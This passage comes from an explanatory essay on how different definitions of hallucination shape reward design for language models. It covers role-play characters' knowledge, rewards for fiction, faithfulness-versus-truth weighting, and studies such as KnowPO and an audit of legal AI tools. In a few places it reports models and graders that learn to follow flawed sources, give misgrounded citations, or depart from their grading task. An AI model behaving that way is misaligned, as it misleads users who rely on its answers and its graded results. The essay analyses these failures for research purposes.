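Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec used a ranking of rules to handle requests for falsehoods. The early 2025 version, which Mowshowitz discusses in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, made "Do not lie" a user-level rule, which users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that users can still override rules at that level in the new version.

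Treating fiction as an override and treating it as a performance lead to the same answer when someone writes "Tell me a lie about your childhood." They could lead to different answers when a user starts a story without announcing it. The user has not explicitly waived anything, but the context may make it clear that both sides are making things up.

### What a character can know

A model playing a character has to leave out much of the information it has. Suppose a model is playing Elizabeth Bennet on the night she first meets Mr Darcy, and a user asks whom she will marry. "Mr Darcy" is the correct answer in the novel, but Elizabeth cannot know it yet.

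*TimeChara* (2024) turns this into a dataset of about 11,000 questions, which place characters at 219 points in time. Its main evaluation used 600 of them because grading all the answers with GPT-4 was expensive. The table shows the kinds of question, with examples for Elizabeth rather than the dataset's own characters.

| The question concerns | Number | Example for Elizabeth that night | A suitable reply |
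|---|---|---|---|
| An event still to come | 200 | "How did Mr Darcy first propose to you?" | She has no idea what the user means |
| A past event the character witnessed | 100 | "Did Mr Darcy dance with you this evening?" | He did not |
| A past event the character missed | 100 | "What did Mr Wickham do at Ramsgate?" | She has never heard of him |
| The character's past, in an open-ended question | 100 | "What is your family like?" | She describes her parents and four sisters |
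| Something that never happened | 100 | "What was it like to grow up in London?" | She grew up in Hertfordshire |

In Liu and colleagues' terms, the model's view includes the whole novel, if the model has learned it, while the character's view stops at that evening. An evaluator has to check the reply against the character's view. If the evaluator used the whole novel, the ternary reward would be +1 for "Mr Darcy" and 0 for "I cannot imagine whom I shall marry", as if the model had forgotten the ending. Training on that reward would teach the model to answer with events the character doesn't yet know about.

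The calibration methods from earlier sections don't help either, because they measure what the model knows. A good model asked ten times whom Elizabeth marries would say Mr Darcy each time. Its semantic entropy would be zero and its confidence fully justified, but the answer would still be wrong for the role.

The models that *TimeChara* tested, including GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, are now obsolete. They were given their roles through prompts, because training a model to play characters at so many different times would be impractical. A developer who wants to reward this skill should likewise state in the prompt when in the story the character is speaking, because otherwise "Mr Darcy" and "I cannot imagine" are both good answers to the same question.

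### What each definition teaches a storyteller

Suppose the user now writes, "Continue the story by revealing what Mara's letter says." The table shows how four simple rewards, each typical of one of the four definitions, would score three replies. None of the rewards was designed for fiction.

| Reward | "He had hidden gold under the stairs." | "Mara had found a letter from her dead brother." | "I don't know what the letter says." |
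|---|---|---|---|
| Factual: share of claims that Wikipedia supports | 0 | 0 | No claims to score |
| Faithfulness: share of claims that the earlier text supports | 0 | 1 | No claims to score |
| Abstention: +1 if right, 0 for no answer, −1 if wrong | −1, if the grader counts an unconfirmed claim as wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Intent: whether the reply reveals the letter's contents | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The factual reward discourages invention, the faithfulness reward discourages new detail, and the abstention reward discourages committing to a plot. Only the intent reward favors the reply the user wanted.

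The binary reward from Chen, Asai and colleagues penalizes only contradictions, so a story about gold under Mara's stairs would probably earn the full reward, because no web page mentions them. But a story in which Napoleon wins at Waterloo would earn 0. A model trained this way could invent freely about unknown people while avoiding alternate history.

Semantic entropy would also be misleading, as it is for "Name a city in France". If ten attempts produced ten different letters, the high entropy would reflect the variety of letters the model can write rather than guessing.

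A developer can adapt all three failing rewards. The factual reward should cover only sincere claims and facts the user wants kept accurate. The faithfulness reward should count only intrinsic hallucinations in the newer sense, penalizing contradictions of the story so far but allowing additions. The confidence reward should ignore how firmly a narrator or character speaks, since a quack doctor in a novel should sound sure of himself.

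The intent reward needs the fewest changes, but it checks very little. A checklist can test whether a poem has seven words to a line, as FAITHQA does, or whether a story reveals a letter's contents. A letter about gold under the stairs passes even if the idea is a cliché. If the user wants accurate history, grading also requires knowledge of that history.

### Experiments on creative writing

The reader who raised the musket example also worried that a default rule against false statements would make models less creative, even with an exception for stories. There is little evidence on this. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when a model writes while using a method meant to reduce hallucination. It did not test training, so its results are only indirect evidence about the rewards above.

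They tried DoLa and Chain of Verification (CoVe) on stories. DoLa is the method from the experiments on counterfactual premises. In CoVe, the model writes a draft, generates questions to check it, answers them, and then revises the draft. They tested retrieval only on programming problems, since a story has no obvious collection of documents to search.

The story test, called CS4, starts with 50 story ideas. For each one, GPT-4 writes a basic story, and the model being tested revises it to meet 7, 15, 23, 31 or 39 requirements, which gives 250 prompts. Banerjee and colleagues measured two things. The first is quality:

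*quality = (coherence rating / 5) × share of requirements met*

A language model supplies both the rating and the verdict on each requirement. The second is diversity, which multiplies three proportions:

*diversity = (distinct 2-word sequences / all 2-word sequences) × (the same for 3 words) × (the same for 4 words)*

If 90% of a story's two-word sequences are distinct, 98% of its three-word sequences and 99% of its four-word sequences, its diversity is 0.87.

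The table gives the approximate change in diversity compared with the same model writing normally. The changes are relative, so a fall of 8% would lower a score from 0.50 to 0.46.

| Model | CoVe | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | +5% to +8% | −8% |
| Llama 8B | +5% to +8% | −2% to −3% |
| Mistral 7B | +2% | −2% to −3% |

Quality hardly changed with either method. Banerjee and colleagues had expected methods for reducing hallucination to lower creativity in general, but CoVe increased it. Results on the programming problems were similar, though DoLa reduced creativity less, and retrieval had no consistent effect.

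To explain DoLa's effect, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether the program it was writing would be creative. The early layers predicted this best, and DoLa subtracts the predictions of an early layer. When the researchers amplified the five layers most linked to creativity and suppressed the five least linked to it, diversity rose without a loss of quality. On stories, they tested this only with Llama 8B.

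These experiments show that a method for reducing hallucination need not make prose more repetitive, but they are much weaker evidence about how inventive the prose is. The diversity score measures variety of wording, so a story with a stale plot and a large vocabulary scores well, and random words would score even higher. CoVe's gain may come from the extra round of revision and have little to do with checking facts. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that asking questions leads the model to explore more ideas, but they did not isolate the cause.

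They also conclude that the pattern is inherent to language models, but a story test on three small models does not support so strong a claim. A better test would train one model with a factual reward and another without it, then have people compare their stories for invention as well as style. General benchmarks such as AlpacaEval cannot replace this comparison because they cover open-ended requests of every kind.

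### When readers take fiction for fact

Allowing invention creates the opposite risk, that a reader will believe an invented detail. Lewis's account suggests that this happens easily because readers assume a story's world matches ours except where the story requires a difference. They can therefore also infer facts about our world from the story. If a novel about Waterloo describes how Hale treats a wound, a reader who knows that Hale is invented may not know whether the treatment is, and may assume that the author looked up how surgeons did it.

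Banning invention would remove the risk of misleading readers, but it would also prevent the model from writing fiction. A developer could instead reward the model for ending a story with a short note that lists what it made up, as many historical novelists do. The note is a sincere assertion, so a factual detector can check it. Readers don't need such a note after a fairy tale, so the reward should apply only where a story could plausibly mislead them.

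Training for this requires a dataset that records who is speaking and what to check each sentence against. Suppose the user asks for a novel that keeps the real dates of the battle (June 18, 1815) and its aftermath.

| Sentence | Speaker and mode | Check against | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hale had joined the army in 1809." | Narrator, performed | The story so far | Permitted invention |
| "The battle began on July 18." | Narrator, performed | The real date, at the user's request | Error |
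| "Napoleon will abdicate in four days." | Hale on the day of the battle, performed | What Hale could know | Error, although true |
| "Hale is invented, but the date of the battle is real." | Model, sincere | The real world | True |
| "Hale was a real surgeon at Waterloo." | Model, sincere | The real world | Factual error |

The label applies to a sentence rather than a whole conversation, because users move between story and fact without warning. After ten pages of a novel, a user may ask, "Did Hale really serve at Waterloo?" The word "really" signals that the question is about the real world, but the earlier pages are still in the prompt, and an entailment detector that treats them as the source would accept "yes".

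Other shifts have no such marker. Suppose the user is playing a soldier, the model is playing Hale, and the user writes, "My head is killing me, doctor. How much paracetamol can I take?" This may be part of the game, or the user may have a headache. In either case Hale could not answer, because nobody used paracetamol in 1815. If the model stayed in character, it would act confused or suggest a period remedy, which could be dangerous for someone who wants real advice.

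As with the choice between answering and abstaining, the right threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the question is sincere, and suppose that staying in character with a sincere user is *L* times as costly as stepping out of the role with one who is playing. The model should step out when:

*p > 1 / (1 + L)*

If wrongly staying in character is nine times as bad as wrongly stepping out, the model should step out whenever the chance of a sincere question is above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. For a question about Hale's favorite wine, where a mistake in either direction hardly matters, *L* is about 1 and the model can go with the more likely reading. After giving the dose in its own voice, the model can offer to return to the story.

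## Training one model under several definitions

A single model may have to summarize the lawyer's memo, give the current law and continue Mara's story. These tasks call for different conflict policies, so a developer who trains one model for all three has to combine the definitions.

### Adding the rewards together

The simplest method is a weighted sum. Let *F* be the share of an answer's claims that the supplied text supports. Let *T* be 1 if the answer gives the true answer to the question, and 0 otherwise. With a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the reward is:

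*R = wF + (1 − w)T*

When the text is right, an accurate answer taken from it scores 1 regardless of the weight. The weight matters when the text is wrong, as with the 2023 memo containing the rule that courts must defer to agencies, which the Supreme Court ended in 2024.

| Answer | *F* | *T* | Reward if *w* = 0.5 | Reward if *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They must" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| "They need not" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
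| "The memo says they must, but the Supreme Court overruled that in 2024" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.6 |

The third answer scores highest if *w* is below two-thirds, and "They must" scores highest if *w* is above it. The developer may have chosen *w* to balance two benchmark scores, but *w* also determines how the model resolves conflicts between the definitions on every prompt. At 0.5, the model learns to add the correction even when the user wants a summary with nothing added, and at 0.8, it learns to repeat the overruled rule even to someone preparing a lawsuit.

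Counting true claims instead of correct answers would create a loophole. "The memo says they must" is true and supported, so it would earn the full reward at any weight, even though the lawyer would still not know about the 2024 ruling.

Mixing tasks has the same effect as mixing rewards. Suppose a share *q* of the training prompts use only the faithfulness reward and the rest use only the truth reward. If nothing in a prompt indicates which reward applies, the average reward for an answer is *qF* + (1 − *q*)*T*, the same weighted sum with *q* as the weight. A developer who adds summarization data could therefore make the model more likely to follow documents when it gives legal advice.

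The reinforcement learning method from Si and colleagues includes a policy of this kind. It adds equally weighted rewards for the short answer, the long answer and the format. Both content rewards treat the passage's answer as correct, even when the passage contradicts the facts by design. A model that gives the true answer in those cases earns neither content reward, so it learns to follow the passage over the facts.

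*KnowPO* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to follow a more selective rule. Each training prompt contains four retrieved documents. If one of them answers the question, the model should follow it. Otherwise, the model should answer from memory. In one example, the model's answer from memory is that Joe Biden is the Democratic candidate in the 2024 U.S. presidential election. When a document reports that Kamala Harris has become the presumed nominee, the preferred answer is Harris. The rejected answers are Biden, which ignores the document, and Mark Kelly, whom the document mentions only as a possible running mate. When the documents instead describe the 1968 election, the preferred answer is Biden and the rejected answer is Hubert Humphrey, the Democratic nominee that year.

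In the second case, the preferred answer is out of date. Zhang, Xu and colleagues allow this deliberately. They require only that the document and the model's memory disagree, so either or both may be wrong. Their method trains a model to choose a source, so the answer is only as accurate as the source it chooses.

The study fine-tuned two now-obsolete models, then trained them on the preference pairs. The table shows how often each model followed a relevant document that contradicted its memory, and how often it kept its own answer when the documents were irrelevant. The medical questions come from a field that the training data did not target.

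| Model and test | Followed the relevant document, before → after | Kept its own answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-7B, general questions | 43.5% → 80.6% | 9.8% → 38.8% |
| Llama-2-13B, general questions | 52.7% → 76.1% | 12.0% → 44.6% |
| Baichuan2-7B, medical questions | 58.7% → 96.2% | 10.7% → 24.1% |
| Llama-2-13B, medical questions | 61.0% → 87.5% | 8.2% → 21.2% |

Both abilities improved and carried over to medicine, although the models still usually abandoned their own answers when the documents were irrelevant. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also varied the ratio of pairs that teach models to use relevant documents to pairs that teach them to ignore irrelevant ones, from 0.2 to 5. As the ratio rose, the models followed relevant documents more often but were also more easily misled by irrelevant ones. A model that could reliably tell the two kinds of document apart would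 not have faced this trade-off.

Answer length also had an unintended effect on which source the model used. In an early version of the data, answers from memory were longer than answers from documents. Baichuan2-7B trained on this version followed relevant documents only 54.5% of the time, compared with 80.6% when the lengths matched.

### Counting either fault

A developer can avoid choosing weights by requiring an answer to pass both tests. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, calls an answer hallucinated if it is incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning that it cites a source that does not support it. An answer is accurate if it is correct and properly cited, and incomplete if the tool refuses or leaves out the citation. The table applies these labels to the question of whether courts must defer.

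| Answer | Correct? | Citation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They need not", citing the 2024 decision | Yes | Grounded | Accurate |
| "They need not", citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Yes | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| "They need not", with no citation | Yes | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| "They must", citing the memo | No | Not assessed | Hallucinated |
| "I can't answer that" | Refusal | Not assessed | Incomplete |

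This rules out two answers that a single definition would accept. An entailment detector that used the memo as its source would accept "They must", and a fact-checker that ignored citations would accept the answer citing *Miranda*. A weighted sum gives both answers partial credit.

Magesh and colleagues found an example of the first kind when testing LexisNexis's research tool. The tool applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, and linked to a real case that describes the test and had not itself been overturned. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also meet that standard.

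Under the stricter definition, three commercial tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of about 200 questions in 2024. LexisNexis's tool answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's answered 42% accurately. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%, so counting only its hallucinations would greatly overstate how useful it was to someone who needed an answer. Companies have since replaced the models behind such tools.

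Under this definition, current law still overrides any document that conflicts with it. "Grounded" here means based on the law that governs the question, so an answer that faithfully reports a case from the wrong jurisdiction is misgrounded. This definition suits a tool that can search for a better source. If the model has only the outdated memo, no direct answer can be both correct and properly cited. With a reward of +1 for accurate, 0 for incomplete and −1 for hallucinated answers, its best options are to refuse or to state the current law without a citation. Magesh and colleagues accept that faithfulness to the prompt would matter more for contract analysis or summarization.

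*FaithfulRAG* (2025) also tries to reduce both faults, but without retraining the model. It argues that earlier methods made models less likely to cling to what they learned in training, but more likely to accept flawed documents. Its method has the model list relevant facts from its training, write a passage from them, and compare that passage with sections of the supplied document before answering. *FaithfulRAG* reports that this reduces both kinds of error and, on one set of reading questions, raises accuracy with sound documents by 1.4 points to 96.6%.

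### Labeling support and truth separately

A dataset that labels an answer only as "hallucinated" doesn't show which definition of hallucination the answer met. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) gives each claim two labels, one for whether the retrieved text supports it and one for whether it is true. The claims came from several small models' answers to 76 questions that call for long explanations, with three Wikipedia passages provided for each question.

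Of the claims from Llama-3B, 91.0% were true, but the passages supported only 37.3%, so at least 91.0 − 37.3 = 53.7% were true but unsupported. A reward for faithfulness alone would penalize these claims even though they were true. Their share is unusually high because the prompt asked for equal numbers of claims from the passages and from the model's own knowledge.

The labels are imperfect. A version of GPT-4o with web search assigned them, and people rechecked only the claims it had labeled false or unverifiable. About 90% of its "true" labels were correct, so false claims labeled true could outnumber the 5.8% of claims labeled false. Two people agreed on truth for 87% of a sample of claims and on support for only 78%, so the support label was hard to apply even though it requires no outside knowledge.

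With both labels, a developer can decide later what to reward. The table shows two possible choices for the lawyer's memo.

| Claim | Label | "Summarize the memo and add nothing" | "What is the law now?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "*Chevron* was a Supreme Court decision" | Supported and true | Reward | Reward |
| "Courts must defer" | Supported but false | Reward | Penalize |
| "The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024" | Unsupported but true | Penalize | Reward |
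| "The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2019" | Unsupported and false | Penalize | Penalize |

The two middle rows reverse. A dataset with a single label has to settle them in advance, usually the same way for every prompt.

Fadeeva and colleagues also use the distinction to detect false claims. A claim's probability of being true is:

*P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true if unsupported)*

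For long answers, an entailment model estimates how likely the passages are to support a claim. The probability the language model gives to the claim's words when it has the passages indicates how likely the claim is to be true if it is supported, and the probability it gives them without the passages indicates how likely the claim is to be true if it is not. If a claim has an 80% chance of being supported, and is 90% likely to be true if supported and 40% likely if not, its overall probability of being true is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%.

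On long answers from Llama-3B, the detector's average precision at finding false claims was 0.14. The best alternative scored 0.12 and random guessing would score about 0.06, so the detector would make a poor reward on its own. In another test, GPT-4o rewrote half the passages to include plausible errors. The model's confidence without the passages was then the best predictor of whether a supported claim was true.

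### Stating the policy in the prompt

Two labels do not tell a model which column of the table applies. Liu and colleagues recommend giving the model the conflict policy explicitly, much as open rubrics state the cost of a mistake. The weight in the reward then depends on the stated policy *P*:

*R = w(P) F + (1 − w(P)) T*

The weight *w* is 1 when the instruction is "Use only the memo" and 0 when it is "Tell me the current law". The developer has still chosen the weights, but which one applies depends on an instruction available to both the model and the user.

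Liu and colleagues leave training models to follow such policies for future work, and *HalluWorld* tests only one policy, that an agent should trust its own observations. Even strong models partly deferred to a signpost that contradicted what they could see. Adding an accurate notice-board raised Claude Opus 4.6's hallucination rate on one game level from 28.4% to 42.0%. In chess, adding a one-line description of the board with two pieces swapped raised GPT-5.5's rate from 0.3% to 4.0%, even though the model could also see the correct board.

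*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest evidence that training can teach models to switch between following a passage and answering from memory. Its prompts come in pairs that share a passage and question but have different instructions. If the passage has London as the capital of France, the right answer is "London" after "Only listen to the context" and "Paris" after "Ignore the context". A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both prompts correctly, so one that always follows the passage would be right on half the prompts but score zero on pairs.

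After fine-tuning on examples like these (2,048 of them for Llama-3.1-8B), versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with seven to nine billion parameters got between 85% and 95% of the pairs right. Llama was also tested on new tasks, where its accuracy fell slightly on questions that needed an extra step of reasoning and much more on arithmetic in which the prompt redefines a number, such as 5 = 9. The models did best when they could copy the answer directly from the passage.

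The wording of the policy mattered too. A model trained with numerical settings, "Context weight: 0" or "Context weight: 1", also followed verbal instructions, but a model trained on verbal instructions did poorly with the numerical settings.

Minder and colleagues then looked for the switch inside Llama. A model passes its text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for every token. They found a single direction in the output of layer 16 that largely determines which source the model follows. If *h* is the output at the last token of the prompt and *u* is that direction, with length 1, they replace *h* with:

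*h − (u · h) u + c u*

This replaces the component of *h* along *u* with a chosen amount, *c*. They set *c* to 6 to make the model answer from the passage and −6 to make it answer from memory. With no instruction in the prompt, the fine-tuned model answered 83% of the pairs correctly this way, compared with 95% when it had the instruction. The same direction worked on 73% of the pairs in the ordinary chat model, which had never trained on the task, much better than instructing that model in words. The chat model evidently already had a way to choose between sources, and fine-tuning taught it to connect the instruction to that choice.

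*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such controls. It cites a 2025 study in which Li and colleagues found that attention heads, the components that carry information between words, could switch between favoring the context and favoring memory when the conflict changed slightly. This does not refute Minder and colleagues' result, because they adjust the combined output of a layer instead of a single head, but they tested the adjustment on only a few kinds of simple question.

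Larger models do not reliably follow a stated policy without such training. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with passages that agreed with the model's belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model believed that boulders had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible passage attributed them to Mars's gravity and the absurd one attributed them to a dance party. When told to rely only on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible one. Guessing among the four options would score 25%.

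The opposite instruction, to use only the passage, also failed. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. Stronger wording changed the scores but not the pattern. Explaining why the passage disagreed with the model's belief helped when the model was supposed to follow the passage and hurt when it was supposed to rely on memory. The explanation therefore persuaded the model to trust the passage without teaching it when to do so.

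Minder and colleagues' approach seems the more promising remedy because their training pairs reward opposite answers to the same question and passage, but their policies offer only two choices. A lawyer may want the memo's account of the facts, the current law and a note of any disagreement, and a model trained to pick one source has not been trained to combine them.

### When the user states no policy

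The main objection is that users rarely say which source the model should follow. Someone who attaches a memo and asks "Must the court defer?" has probably not considered that the memo and the law might differ, so the model has to infer which one to answer from.

Without training for this, the result can depend on features of the text that have little to do with the user's purpose. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier experiments that seem to disagree. In a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, models kept their own answer 47% of the time when the researchers swapped a name in a passage. In a later study by Xie and colleagues, models followed the passage 96% of the time when it argued fluently for the false answer. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence, which would make models more likely to accept a well-written mistake than a clumsy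 one, but the studies also used different models.

A developer can instead set a default. For example, a company that sells a contract summarizer can state in the instructions that precede every conversation that the contract overrides everything else. This works for a product with one purpose, but in a general assistant the right policy can change from one message to the next. Minder and colleagues describe a user who supplies an opinion article and asks for its main argument, then for criticisms of it. The first answer should come from the article, but the second should draw on outside knowledge. If the model trusted the document by default, it would answer the second request with the author's view of the critics.

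The model could also ask, and Liu and colleagues mention interaction with the user as one way to discover a policy. A question is worthwhile only if the possible policies lead to different answers. Suppose the model's best guess about the policy has a probability *p* of being right, a wrong guess costs *L* and a question costs the user *k* in time and annoyance. If the user's reply would settle the matter, the model should ask when:

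*(1 − p) L > k*

If a wrong guess is 20 times as bad as asking a question, the model should ask unless it is at least 95% sure. Training has to penalize each question, or the model will learn to ask every time. The user may also lack the information to choose well. If the model asks "Should I rely on your memo?", the lawyer who trusts it will say yes. A useful question would have to mention the 2024 ruling, so the model might as well report the conflict and answer.

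Another option is to have a grader infer what the user wanted and apply the matching reward. Occasional mistakes by the grader do limited harm. If it picks the wrong policy at random for 10% of the prompts, the average reward is still 0.9 for an answer that fits the right policy and 0.1 for one that fits only the wrong policy. Consistent mistakes do more harm, because a grader that always mistook unmarked reading exercises for sincere evidence would train the model to correct every one of them.

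Graders can also apply their own knowledge instead of the policy. Sun and colleagues gave a model a passage recommending motor oil and sandpaper for toothache, and asked whether someone can treat a toothache at home. The model repeated the passage, including its "yes", which was the expected answer. GPT-4o, acting as judge, marked this incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although its task was only to compare the response with the expected answer. On 50 examples, its agreement with people was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while people agreed with each other at 0.90. A developer would not want a chatbot to give that advice, but a judge that marks such responses incorrect will turn a reward for faithfulness into a reward for truth whenever the two conflict.

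A safer design has the people who write the training prompts record which policy they had in mind. The grader then applies the recorded policy, and only the model has to infer it from the prompt. This teaches the model to use whatever cues the writers left, such as "summarize" or "next month's case". Where there are no cues, the average reward is again a weighted sum. If a share *q* of the people who wrote "Must the court defer?" wanted only the memo's answer, that sum is *qF* + (1 − *q*)*T*. By the earlier calculation, the model will learn to give the memo's rule and the correction together unless more than two-thirds of them wanted the memo alone.
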